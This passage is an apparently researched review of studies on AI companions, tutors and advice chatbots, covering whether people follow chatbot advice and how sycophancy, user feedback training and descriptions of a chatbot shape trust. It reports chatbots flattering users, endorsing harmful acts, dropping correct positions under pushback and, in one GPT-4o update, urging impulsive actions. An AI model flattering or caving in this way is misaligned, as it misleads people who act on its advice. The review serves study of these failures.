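Cassell's team built the findings into a virtual algebra tutor called Jayden and tried three versions on about 60 students. One version stuck to the task, another built rapport at a steady rate, and the third adapted to each student. Preliminary results suggested that students might learn more from the adaptive version, especially about principles.

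Sandra Calvert, a psychologist at Georgetown University, reported a different result in *Socializing Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Her group found that "math talk" with Dora, the television cartoon character, improved children's maths but small talk did not.

In *Young Children's Mathematical Learning From Intelligent Characters*, Calvert, Putnam and colleagues report three studies in which 217 children, aged about five on average, played a maths game with the character Dora, who talked with them. According to Education Week (2019), the character still needed a person behind the scenes. Children who felt closer to Dora, and those who talked more about the maths, answered faster and more accurately. BOLD's *Children's favorite media characters as teachers* reports that the children who felt closest to her also made more small talk.

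Children who felt closer to Dora did better at maths, but the chat that came with closeness didn't help. The researchers didn't assign children to feel close to Dora, and those who did may have paid more attention. The Digital Wellness Lab points out that children answered just as quickly when a voice with no character responded to them, which suggests that getting a relevant response mattered more than who gave it. The researchers tested the children straight after the game, so the studies can't show whether the learning lasted.

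Calvert suggests that small talk may matter for Cassell's virtual peers because children are meeting them for the first time, whereas they already trust Dora. That could be right, but the studies also differ in the children's ages and the subjects taught. The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. When a student makes a mistake, Jayden says that the answer isn't quite right and adds, "Don't worry, I think these are hard too." The reassurance is social, but it comes with a correction and helps the student continue with the algebra. A companion that chats warmly about the user's day but never corrects anything would have rapport without using it to help the user learn.

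Cassell's work with autistic children suggests caution in judging progress from the chats themselves. Children aged 9 to 14 gave more relevant replies to a virtual peer than to a real child, using skills that their parents and teachers thought they lacked. They had not learned these skills in a 20-minute session, so the setting must have made them easier to use. A shy adult may likewise talk easily with a companion but struggle to talk at a party.

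Her team later had children operate the virtual peer, choosing what it said to a child in another room and revising choices that had gone badly. In later role play with other children, these children were more likely to use the skills than when they had learned them from the explanatory stories their school used. This is promising for practice, but the children directed the character rather than befriending it.

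### Speaking English with Replika

At least one controlled study has measured a skill after practice with Replika itself. In *Investigating the Impacts of Voice-based Student-Chatbot Interactions in the Classroom*, Azizimajd, a master's student at Razi University in Iran, describes an eight-week course taken by sixty Iranian learners with upper-intermediate English. One group did speaking activities in class with Replika's voice chat, and the other had conventional lessons.

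All the learners took a speaking test before and after the course. After adjusting for the first test, Azizimajd found that the Replika group spoke significantly more fluently than the control group at the end. The Replika group also reported less anxiety about speaking English. The test results support app reviewers' own reports that Replika had helped them practise the language.

The study was a quasi-experiment without full random assignment, so the groups may have differed in ways that the first test did not detect. Fluency is also only part of speaking well, and a learner can become faster without making fewer mistakes. Language practice may suit Replika unusually well, because talking more is a large part of the exercise. Someone practising how to refuse a request or take criticism needs a partner who behaves in a particular way, which this study did not require of Replika. The learners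 were also in a class, following a course with a test at the end.

### Adding tasks and tests to a companion

Users of commercial companions mostly choose the subject, decide when to stop and judge for themselves how it went. Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks* quotes the autism researcher Catherine Lord, who says real data on therapeutic benefit is lacking and thinks such apps should be tested in trials, as new drugs are. Koegel told Dolan that few commercial programs have been validated and that their makers seldom measure whether users improve outside the app.

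Luka could test Blush by giving a random half of new users comments on their messages while the other half only talked to the characters. Some of the characters would have to lose interest for this to be a fair test of practice. After a month, every user would talk to a stranger who politely turned them down at some point. Luka could later survey users about how many real dates they had been on.

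Mina can add some of the missing structure herself. She could list her father's likely objections, tell the chatbot not to concede until she has answered them, and ask it to criticize one reply at a time and suggest an alternative. The models that gave in too easily in Shaikh and colleagues' study date from 2023. Current ones may hold out better, but she would be unwise to rely on their praise, and trying the conversation on a friend would be a better check.

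## Personal advice from chatbots: who follows it and what flattery does

Most people who take a personal problem to a chatbot want to know what to do, rather than to rehearse doing it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6% of the conversations it covered, from March and April, were requests of this kind. Three-quarters of those concerned health, work, relationships or money. Giving advice is the most basic form of coaching, since it involves no exercises and the adviser may never hear what happened. How much it matters depends on whether people act on it.

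### A trial of GPT-4o as an adviser

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran a trial to test whether people follow personal advice from a chatbot. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* that 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, each talked for 20 minutes with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Before the conversation, participants chose health, careers or relationships as their topic, answered 16 questions about that part of their lives, and filled in questionnaires on mood and well-being.

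The researchers then randomly assigned them to nine conditions. In eight, GPT-4o advised them on their problem. These conditions covered every combination of three choices about the model's instructions: whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps or general advice, and whether they included the participant's personal details and answers. In the ninth, the control, people chatted about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

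A second program screened GPT-4o's replies and sent any that looked harmful back to be rewritten. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all replies might have contained harmful advice. Without the screening, those replies would have reached 22 people. The rate is low, but it excludes any harmful advice the program missed. The researchers trained the program on ratings from professionals, who often disagreed about what was harmful.

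Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about a hobby.

### What the hobby group reveals about self-reports

The researchers had told GPT-4o only to keep the control conversations on the hobby, but it made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. Someone who talked about gardening might have picked up a tip about compost, tried it, and truthfully answered yes. So part of the 59.5% probably reflects how readily people try small, pleasant suggestions. Nobody checked what participants had done, so some of it may also come from faulty memory or from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

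The 75.6% therefore can't mean that GPT-4o changed how three-quarters of people dealt with their problems. The 16-point difference between the groups is better evidence, because forgetfulness and politeness should raise both figures by similar amounts. But the difference is still hard to interpret, because people with a problem got more advice than people with a hobby and had more reason to act.

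The trial also can't show what people would have done without any advice. Suppose a chatbot tells 100 people with a sore knee to see a doctor, and 75 go. If 50 of those 75 would have gone anyway, the advice changed what 25 people did. To measure that effect, the researchers would have needed another group with the same problems and no chatbot.

### Personal details and high stakes

Of the three settings, only access to personal information detectably changed whether people followed the advice. It raised the share who did from 73.6% to 77.7%, or about one extra person in 25, though the plausible increase ranged from almost nothing to 8 percentage points. The chatbot did not give more advice when it had the information, so the researchers suggest that the advice fitted people's circumstances better. They also suspect the effect could be larger in commercial products, which may remember hundreds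 of conversations.

A later trial at Google DeepMind gives some reason to doubt that. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One group's chatbot had a summary of a long survey about the user, a second group's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's had neither. After the first conversation, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the advice than the third group (d of about 0.4). All three groups became more receptive over the five days, and the survey group caught up somewhat.

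Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot they have just met seems to know them. That can't explain the result for the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. But it had the same instructions for tailoring its replies, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these may have caused the difference. The two trials also measured different things. Akbulut and colleagues asked how people felt about the advice on the day, while the UK researchers asked weeks later what people had done. Someone might dislike being reminded of their divorce and still follow a suggestion that takes it into account. Together, the trials suggest that personal information has a modest effect on whether people follow advice, and that the effect depends on how the chatbot uses that information.

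In the UK study, Luettgau and colleagues used software to rate the stakes of the main advice in each conversation, meaning how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. More than 60% of people followed advice rated as having high or very high stakes, and the researchers found no evidence that people followed it less often than trivial advice. Among people who called their problem very severe, 62% followed the advice. The researchers conclude that users don't adjust their reliance on a chatbot to the possible consequences, so developers should build in protections instead of trusting users to be careful.

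That may be right, but the software rated the most important advice in the conversation, and people may have acted on an easier part of it. Someone advised to update their CV and then leave their job could update the CV, stay in the job, and report having followed the advice.

### No lasting difference in well-being

The researchers combined 90 questions on mood, sleep, symptoms, work and social life into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had received advice on a problem scored slightly lower (about 0.09 standard deviations) than those who had talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the difference was about 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

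The abstract's phrase "temporarily reduced well-being" refers to a drop relative to the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues think that talking about hobbies cheered people up for a while. The comparison doesn't show that people who got advice felt worse than before the conversation. Talking about a failing relationship for 20 minutes is probably less enjoyable than talking about a hobby.

Personal information made a small difference here too. People whose chatbot had it scored 0.05 higher at follow-up than people whose chatbot did not, but no higher than the hobby group. Because an average can hide harm to some people, the trial also measured how many participants got noticeably worse on short tests of depression or anxiety. Between 6% and 8% did, at much the same rate in every condition.

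People who followed the personal advice improved more than those who didn't. The same was true of people who followed advice about their hobbies, and if anything the difference was larger. This may be because people who are ready to make changes both follow more advice and feel better anyway.

The lack of a lasting benefit is some evidence that chatting about a problem doesn't make people happier for long, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of the advice. A better job application written in early July may not lead to an interview by the end of the month, and a painful but sensible decision can lower someone's mood for longer than that. The trial also had no group that went without the chatbot, so it couldn't show whether both kinds of conversation helped a little or neither did.

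### One conversation and many

The trial shows that a chatbot can influence people without having a relationship with them. Participants had talked with the chatbot for only 20 minutes and had been warned to treat its advice with caution, yet most said they acted on it. Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year already trusts it far more.

It can't show what happens to that trust over time. A user who gets one bad suggestion from a companion can discover the mistake and become more careful, or can come back the next evening and get more advice based on the first. One session also gives people little opportunity to stop asking anyone else. Over five days, Akbulut and colleagues saw a possible sign of this. People became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, except in the survey group, where comfort with friends and experts held steady. Everyone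 in that trial used a chatbot, though, so the change may have had another cause, such as answering the same questions twice. (Attachment is a separate matter, which another UK trial followed for a month.)

In the UK trial, overall sycophancy was not related to whether people followed the chatbot's advice, but in an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot flattered them more were more likely to follow it. The researchers didn't control how much flattery each person got, but another team did.

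### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy. This means affirming the user's actions or self-image, even by contradicting what the user literally wrote. For example, if a user writes that they think they did something wrong, the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts them but still flatters them.

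The researchers tested 11 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, including GPT-4o, on three collections of text. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was wrong. The vote had gone against the writer in every chosen post. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature. Another language model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

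On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit conflicts and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. For the ordinary requests, people endorsed 39% of the actions, and the researchers report that the models' rate was 48% higher.

The paper's main finding is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure appears to be the average of the three gaps in percentage points (48, 51 and 47). If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the ordinary requests, well over twice the human rate.

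The figures are less dramatic than they look, for two reasons. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers selected posts where the verdict went against the writer. For the other two collections, they counted only replies that explicitly took a side. With a typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts. The models usually avoided a clear verdict, but when they gave one, they sided with the user about half the time, which is still poor coaching.

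More recent figures for a single product are lower, though they measure something different from the endorsement rates in *Science*. Anthropic used a classifier to detect sycophancy in Claude's conversations in spring 2026 and found it in 9% of those where people wanted guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. In relationship conversations, Claude typically gets one side of a quarrel, and users push back more often than they do on other subjects. The rate of sycophancy rose from 9% to 18% when users pushed back. Anthropic makes Claude, and the classifier was itself another version of Claude.

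### What flattering advice did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum, in which the community had judged the person to be wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds of live chat with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

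The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after flattering replies than after critical ones, in points on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
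| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating is, although nobody sent the letters as part of the experiment.

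The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already knew more about the quarrel than any chatbot could tell them. The live chat is probably the best guide to ordinary use, and one conversation still moved people's certainty by a full point. Some of them may well have been in the right. The researchers had the forum's verdict on the imagined conflicts but only the participant's account of the real ones, so they can't say how often the flattery was wrong in the real ones.

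The title's "dependence" refers to people's stated wish to use the chatbot again, which falls well short of emotional dependence.

A more serious limitation is that the experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often took "neutral" replies as mild approval. The one-point gap in certainty could therefore mean that flattery made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with 1,099 participants that did include a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, flattery did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes aren't quite the same as those in the *Science* experiments, but the result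 suggests that criticism accounted for a good part of the differences found there.

This is partly good news for coaching, since it would mean that a chatbot can make users more willing to apologise by pointing out their part in a quarrel.

The first two experiments also varied how the advice was presented. In one, half the replies were warm and humanlike and half were neutral and machine-like. In the other, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply. Neither change altered how much flattery affected people's certainty or their willingness to reconcile. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Telling users that their adviser is a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them. The tone result also suggests that a coach can be friendly to users without doing this kind of damage, as long as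 it can still disagree with them.

### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues ran their own longer trial in early 2026 with 1,364 American adults. Some had 12 conversations over three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the rest had no chatbot. The researchers chose topics where approval might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People felt more understood by the flattering chatbot than by the neutral one, and said they were more likely to act on its advice. By the end they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. But they were less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They didn't spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think real conversations seemed less rewarding compared with a chatbot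 that always made people feel understood.

The difference in satisfaction was small, at a fifth of a point, and satisfaction was one of the trial's exploratory measures. Measuring only the hours people spent with friends would have missed the change, so displacement may begin with how people feel about their friends before it affects how often they see them. The three-week trial is closer to life with a companion than a single session is, but it is still short compared with the months or years that some people spend with theirs. Its chatbot also forgot everything between conversations, unlike most companions.

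### Why approval and correction pull apart

Suppose Mina decides to leave her engineering course before telling her father, and asks a chatbot what it thinks. One possible reply praises her for taking charge of her life. Another points out that her father pays the fees and may hear the news from the university, in which case he would be angry about being kept in the dark as well as about her leaving. Mina gives a thumbs up to the reply that praises her.

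Companies use judgements like Mina's to train their models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they will like, and the company adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that score well. This works well when people can tell whether a reply is good by reading it. But Mina will only find out how good the advice was at home some weeks later, after her judgement has already been added to the training data.

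Coaches also need clients to like them enough to come back, but they are supposed to accept an awkward session if it prevents a bad decision. In the *Science* experiments, people rated flattering replies as better, trusted the source more and were more willing to return. Training a chatbot on those ratings would make it flatter users more, even if nobody at the company wanted that. Cheng and colleagues add that companies have little reason to prevent this, since flattery also keeps people using the product.

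In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which weakened the main reward signal. Replika also learned from such votes, and its replies showed almost no disapproval when researchers tested it.

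It is too simple to say that models learn to flatter because people reward agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used three large collections of human judgements to measure how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Often the user was right, so agreeing was correct.

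The exceptions matter for coaching. When users made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, preferences favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models. In a collection designed to capture diverse values from five countries, preferences went against it by 2.3 points. People's preferences seem to depend a good deal on who they are and what they think they are judging.

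Companies also use language models as judges, and a judge given well-meant values can end up rewarding sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write marking guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony told the judge to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model with 20 such guides, and with 20 others that favoured the opposite values. It agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test questions with the first set and 36.9% with the second. The difference is modest, and the team had picked values likely to cause this problem. But the largest gap, about 6 percentage points, came from the guide for supportiveness, a quality most makers of companions want in their product.

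The same study found that models agree inappropriately more often when they have information about the user. The researchers gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a question written to elicit agreement with that user. Inappropriate agreement rose for every model, by 0.3 to 21.4 points, with an average of 7. A profile of someone else had little effect. In the UK trial, personal information made people slightly more likely to follow advice. A companion that remembers its user might therefore give advice that its user is more likely to follow, while correcting the user less often, though neither study tested the two effects together.

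Companies can evidently build models that are rarely sycophantic, however. Without a profile, the 14 models' rates of inappropriate agreement on the same questions ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to flatter the user. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with yes-or-no questions in which the user hinted at the answer. The instruction "Do not be sycophantic" helped somewhat with Claude models, did little for most others and made some of them worse. *ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier paper that Cheng co-wrote, likewise found that some kinds of social sycophancy were hard to remove by instructions or further training.

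Changing the reward has worked better. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split it into five parts, including separate rewards for being correct, resisting pressure and keeping a consistent position. This reduced sycophancy in all five models they trained. On one existing test, the tendency to adopt an answer the user had suggested fell by up to 17 points. Such tests are more like quizzes than conversations about personal problems.

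Anthropic trained Claude to be less sycophantic when giving relationship advice. It identified ways users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail, and invented training conversations that included them. It then had the new model, Opus 4.7, continue from the opening of real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic on relationship questions half as often as the previous model, Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were clingy. An older model changed its answer under pressure, while Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were fine but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the chat. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from this training, because much else had changed between the two models.

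Efforts to reduce flattery can go too far. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model pushed to resist its users may also ignore them when they have a good point. If Mina explains that her father already knows and has offered to help, a good adviser should drop its objection at once.

These tests all measured what models write, but the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues shows how one remedy affected people. Its neutral chatbot was GPT-4o with a second step that removed any validating language from its replies. People who used it for three weeks ended up slightly more satisfied with their social lives than those who used the flattering version, and their mood was no worse. These participants could not choose their chatbot, so the researchers also let 500 other people try all three versions without labels and pick one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% picked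 the flattering one. They mostly said that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than people who picked another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

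## The MIT experiment: how a description of the chatbot changes the experience

A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Arizona State University changed only what people heard about a chatbot beforehand, whereas most of the experiments on flattery changed what the chatbot wrote. For *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited 310 people to try a mental health companion and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Participants were therefore reviewing a product more than seeking help, though some brought up troubles of their own. The session lasted about 30 minutes, according to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*

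The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. They told the first group that the chatbot had no motives, the second that it cared about their well-being, and the third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) adds that the deception was supposedly meant to make them buy the service.

Within each group, about half the people talked to GPT-3 (160 in total), the model Replika had tried out in 2020. The others (150 in total) talked to ELIZA, a 1960s MIT program that uses simple rules to turn a user's words into stock replies.

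Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "The agent is trustworthy" from 1 to 7 and gave their own view of the chatbot's motives. Software also scored the tone of every message. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's mood improved, whether the advice was sound or whether people acted on it.

### How many people believed the description

According to MIT News, 88% of the caring group believed that the chatbot cared, and 79% of the no-motive group believed that it had no motives. Only 44% of the manipulative group believed what they had been told. Ruby Liu, one of the lead researchers, suggested that a warning makes people suspicious in general, so they form their own opinion instead of accepting the one they are given.

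Axios gives 24% instead of 44% for the manipulative group, and the paper's supplement supports the lower figure. The supplement doesn't list how many people perceived each motive, but these numbers can be inferred from its average ratings. For example, among GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot was manipulative, every average is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests a group of 16. About 52 GPT-3 users were told that the chatbot was manipulative, so at most 31% of them can have believed it.

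By the same method, only about 15 of the 150 ELIZA users thought it cared, so at most 28% of ELIZA users in the caring group can have accepted the description. The 88% figure must therefore apply to GPT-3 users.

The people who rejected the warning were probably right, since all three groups used the same chatbots and nothing suggests that either chatbot was meant to sell anything. So their disbelief doesn't show that users would fail to notice real manipulation.

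### What the description did to the ratings

The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, grouped by the description people had heard. The figures come from the supplement to *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*.

| Rating | GPT-3: no motive | GPT-3: manipulative | GPT-3: caring | ELIZA: no motive | ELIZA: manipulative | ELIZA: caring |
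|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| Empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 | 1.49 | 1.62 | 1.96 |
| Effective in giving mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
| Generally helpful | 4.24 | 4.50 | 4.96 | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.33 |
| Would like to talk again | 3.63 | 3.48 | 4.52 | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.31 |

With GPT-3, the caring description raised the empathy rating by about a point compared with the no-motive description, and the rating for mental health advice by almost as much. The warning lowered trust by about three-quarters of a point but hardly changed what people thought of the advice. Ratings of general helpfulness did not differ significantly between the three groups.

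The differences are much larger when the researchers group people by the motive they perceived. GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot cared gave it 5.17 for trustworthiness, while those who thought it manipulative gave it 2.38. That gap is more than twice the one between the groups that had heard those two descriptions. But the researchers didn't assign people's beliefs, so, as in the Stanford interviews, the belief could be a result of the experience as well as a cause. The smaller difference in the table, between people randomly assigned to each description, measures the effect of the description itself.

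The caring group also agreed more than the others that the statement had influenced their view of the chatbot, averaging 4.57 out of 7. People can apparently notice that a description is affecting them and still give higher ratings.

### Did users and chatbot reinforce each other?

The researchers also describe a feedback loop. GPT-3 continues the text it receives, so a warm message makes a warm reply more likely, which then confirms the user's belief that the chatbot cares. Ed Finn, the Arizona State member of the team, said in ASU News' *Friend or foe?* that "mistrust breeds deeper mistrust". A user who expects manipulation may write curt or accusing messages, get cooler replies and take them as proof.

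The data support the downward half of the loop better than the upward half. The researchers used two programs to score tone throughout each conversation. Among people who thought GPT-3 was manipulative, both the user's messages and the chatbot's grew more negative with both programs. Among those who thought it cared, the chatbot's messages grew slightly more positive, but the trend was significant with only one program. The users' messages did not become significantly more positive with either.

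Even the downward trend is based on about 16 people and on what they said about the chatbot's motives after the conversation. A chat that went badly for some other reason could have made them suspicious. A firmer test would compare the tone of the three randomly assigned groups, or give some users a chatbot that doesn't match their tone. The team told MIT News that it wanted to try something like the second test, for example by giving a very positive user a neutral or slightly negative chatbot.

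That could be useful in coaching, but if Mina believes her chatbot is on her side and writes to it accordingly, a model that matches her tone may become steadily more encouraging about a plan that needs work.

### Why the description did little for ELIZA

Users disliked ELIZA however it had been described to them. All three groups rated it above 6 out of 7 for being repetitive and for often saying things that made no sense. Its ratings for trust, empathy and advice were almost all below 2, so a warning could not have lowered them much.

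A description of a chatbot influences users most when the chatbot's replies are ambiguous. If GPT-3 answers a complaint about work with "That sounds exhausting", the reply could come from something that cares, something that wants to sell a subscription, or something with no motive, and the description helps the user decide which. A garbled reply from ELIZA fits none of these very well. ELIZA's fixed rules also make its replies depend less on the user's tone, which weakens any feedback loop between user and chatbot.

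Descriptions may influence users' experience of today's much better models even more, but the experiment can't establish this because it compared only two systems, which differed in almost everything. Descriptions could also matter less now, because a stronger model gives users more evidence to judge it by, and people already have opinions formed over years of use. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer model.

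### How Replika describes itself

Replika's makers have described its character and motives since the beginning. The earliest phrase in the table below comes from a company blog post quoted in an article reposted by ISPR, a website about research on presence. The 2024 wording comes from Replika's App Store page. The undated slogan appears in a guide by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The two most recent phrases come from a post by Klochko and the June 2026 App Store description.

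| Date | Replika's words | What a user might expect |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2017 | "an AI that you nurture and raise" | A pupil that needs the user |
| 2024 | "it genuinely cares about you" | A friend with feelings and good motives |
| Undated | "Always here to listen and talk. Always on your side" | Constant company, and support in any quarrel |
| May 2026 | "We're building AI that cares" | Good motives built in by the company |
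| June 2026 | "the AI to do life with" | A partner that helps the user act on plans |

No study seems to have tested these phrases, so the last column is an interpretation. But "it genuinely cares about you" is very close to the description that raised GPT-3's ratings in the MIT experiment, and the real product repeats that message in far more ways than the experiment, which used a single statement before the chat.

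The invitation to teach has lasted longest. In 2024 Luka asked users to "teach Replika about the world and yourself", and the request was still on a Replika help page in September 2026. The invitation gives users a reason to confide and a sense that the companion is partly their own work. It may also have encouraged the belief, common in the Stanford interviews, that users could pass their personality on to the app. The role of pupil is awkward for a coach, because pupils don't usually correct their teachers. The promise to be "always on your side" creates a similar problem when the user should apologise.

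The 2026 wording promises more change in the user's life. According to the App Store text, the right AI "doesn't keep you in" but helps you find a way forward. Klochko goes further in her post, writing that researchers have found "again and again" that Replika deepens human connection and makes people more social and confident. She quotes a user from Guingrich and Graziano's 2023 survey but does not mention their later randomized trial, which detected no such benefit. A newcomer who reads the post therefore comes to expect certain results from the chatbot as well as certain motives.

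Elsewhere the company is much more sober. Another of its help pages calls Replika "still a tool" without thoughts, feelings or self-awareness, and warns that it may claim to be sentient because its training rewards realistic replies. A user could easily see the promise of care before downloading the app and never open the help page. The chatbot's own claims, made in the middle of a conversation, may count for more than either. (Complaints to regulators about Replika's marketing belong to the later account of the law.)

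### Placebo or sales technique?

Pat Pataranutaporn told ASU News that the idea for the experiment came from the placebo effect, in which a sugar pill can help patients who believe in it. A similar effect might justify describing a chatbot warmly. Coaching involves tedious or frightening tasks, and people are more likely to try them if they expect them to work. If Mina believes that her chatbot wants her to succeed, she may rehearse more often and answer its questions more honestly, which would help her even if the belief is false. The MIT researchers think that believing in a chatbot's empathy could help in mental health treatment, and Finn worries that people who are suspicious of AI will end up fighting it instead of working with it.

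The experiment doesn't demonstrate a placebo effect in this sense, because it measured users' opinions of the chatbot, not their health. Studies that measured performance have had mixed results. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people solved word puzzles after hearing that an AI would adjust the difficulty to suit them, based on their webcam image or their errors. No such adjustment took place. The description raised their expectations and, in a second experiment, their opinion of their own performance, but did not significantly change their error rate.

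Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, found a hint that people's beliefs about an AI can also affect their performance. Participants had to tell letters apart while an AI supposedly adapted the screen. They did slightly better when they thought the AI was there, apparently because they took in information faster. They expected it to help even when the researchers had said it would make them worse. As in the MIT experiment, it was hard to make people believe the negative description.

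Earlier work by the MIT group is closer to coaching. Axios reports that people were more motivated to learn from a virtual instructor who looked like someone they admired, and more likely to call the AI a good teacher, though their test scores did not necessarily improve. The motivation may still help them learn later if it keeps them practising for months. But a company that measures only satisfaction and return visits would count such an instructor as a success whether or not people learned more.

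The main objection to the placebo defence is that a description can raise users' trust in a chatbot without improving its advice. In the MIT experiment, describing the chatbot as caring raised the rating for its mental health advice from 3.65 to 4.52, although the model was the same. A company could get the same increase by rewriting its App Store page, which costs far less than improving the advice. Users would also trust the chatbot's mistakes more, and the researchers warned that people might follow incorrect advice as a result. Pattie Maes, who led the MIT group, told Axios that it is better to present such systems as fallible, so that people make up their own minds.

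A company could encourage users by raising their expectations of the practice, without claiming that the chatbot has feelings or giving a discouraging warning. For example, "Saying it aloud a few times may make the real conversation easier" gives Mina a reason to persist, and researchers can test whether it is true. Replika's own help page contradicts the claim "It genuinely cares about you." A trial could test whether the honest message motivates people as well as the claim that the chatbot cares, by giving two groups the same exercises with different messages. That question is still open.

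### Friend, tool or machine

The closest follow-up to the MIT experiment changed how people thought about language models in general. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch no video or one of three, each under five minutes long. The videos presented language models as machines with inner workings, as tools for certain tasks, or as potential companions. All participants then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions.

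People who saw the companion video gave higher average ratings (2.76 out of 7) than everyone else (2.40). Their ratings were higher for emotional and cognitive capacities, but not for bodily ones such as feeling tired. Yet they trusted the models' output less than people who saw the tool video did (4.31 compared with 4.77). In the MIT experiment, describing the chatbot as caring had raised trust, but that description was about one chatbot's intentions towards the user in a personal conversation. People may see a companion as having more of a mind without considering it a better source of facts.

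Nine months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people and got the same effect on beliefs. This time participants also answered eight obscure factual questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta, whose answers were sometimes wrong or self-contradictory. The videos affected behavior less than beliefs. Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video made a difference only for self-contradictory answers, of which its viewers accepted 57%, compared with 62% across all the groups.

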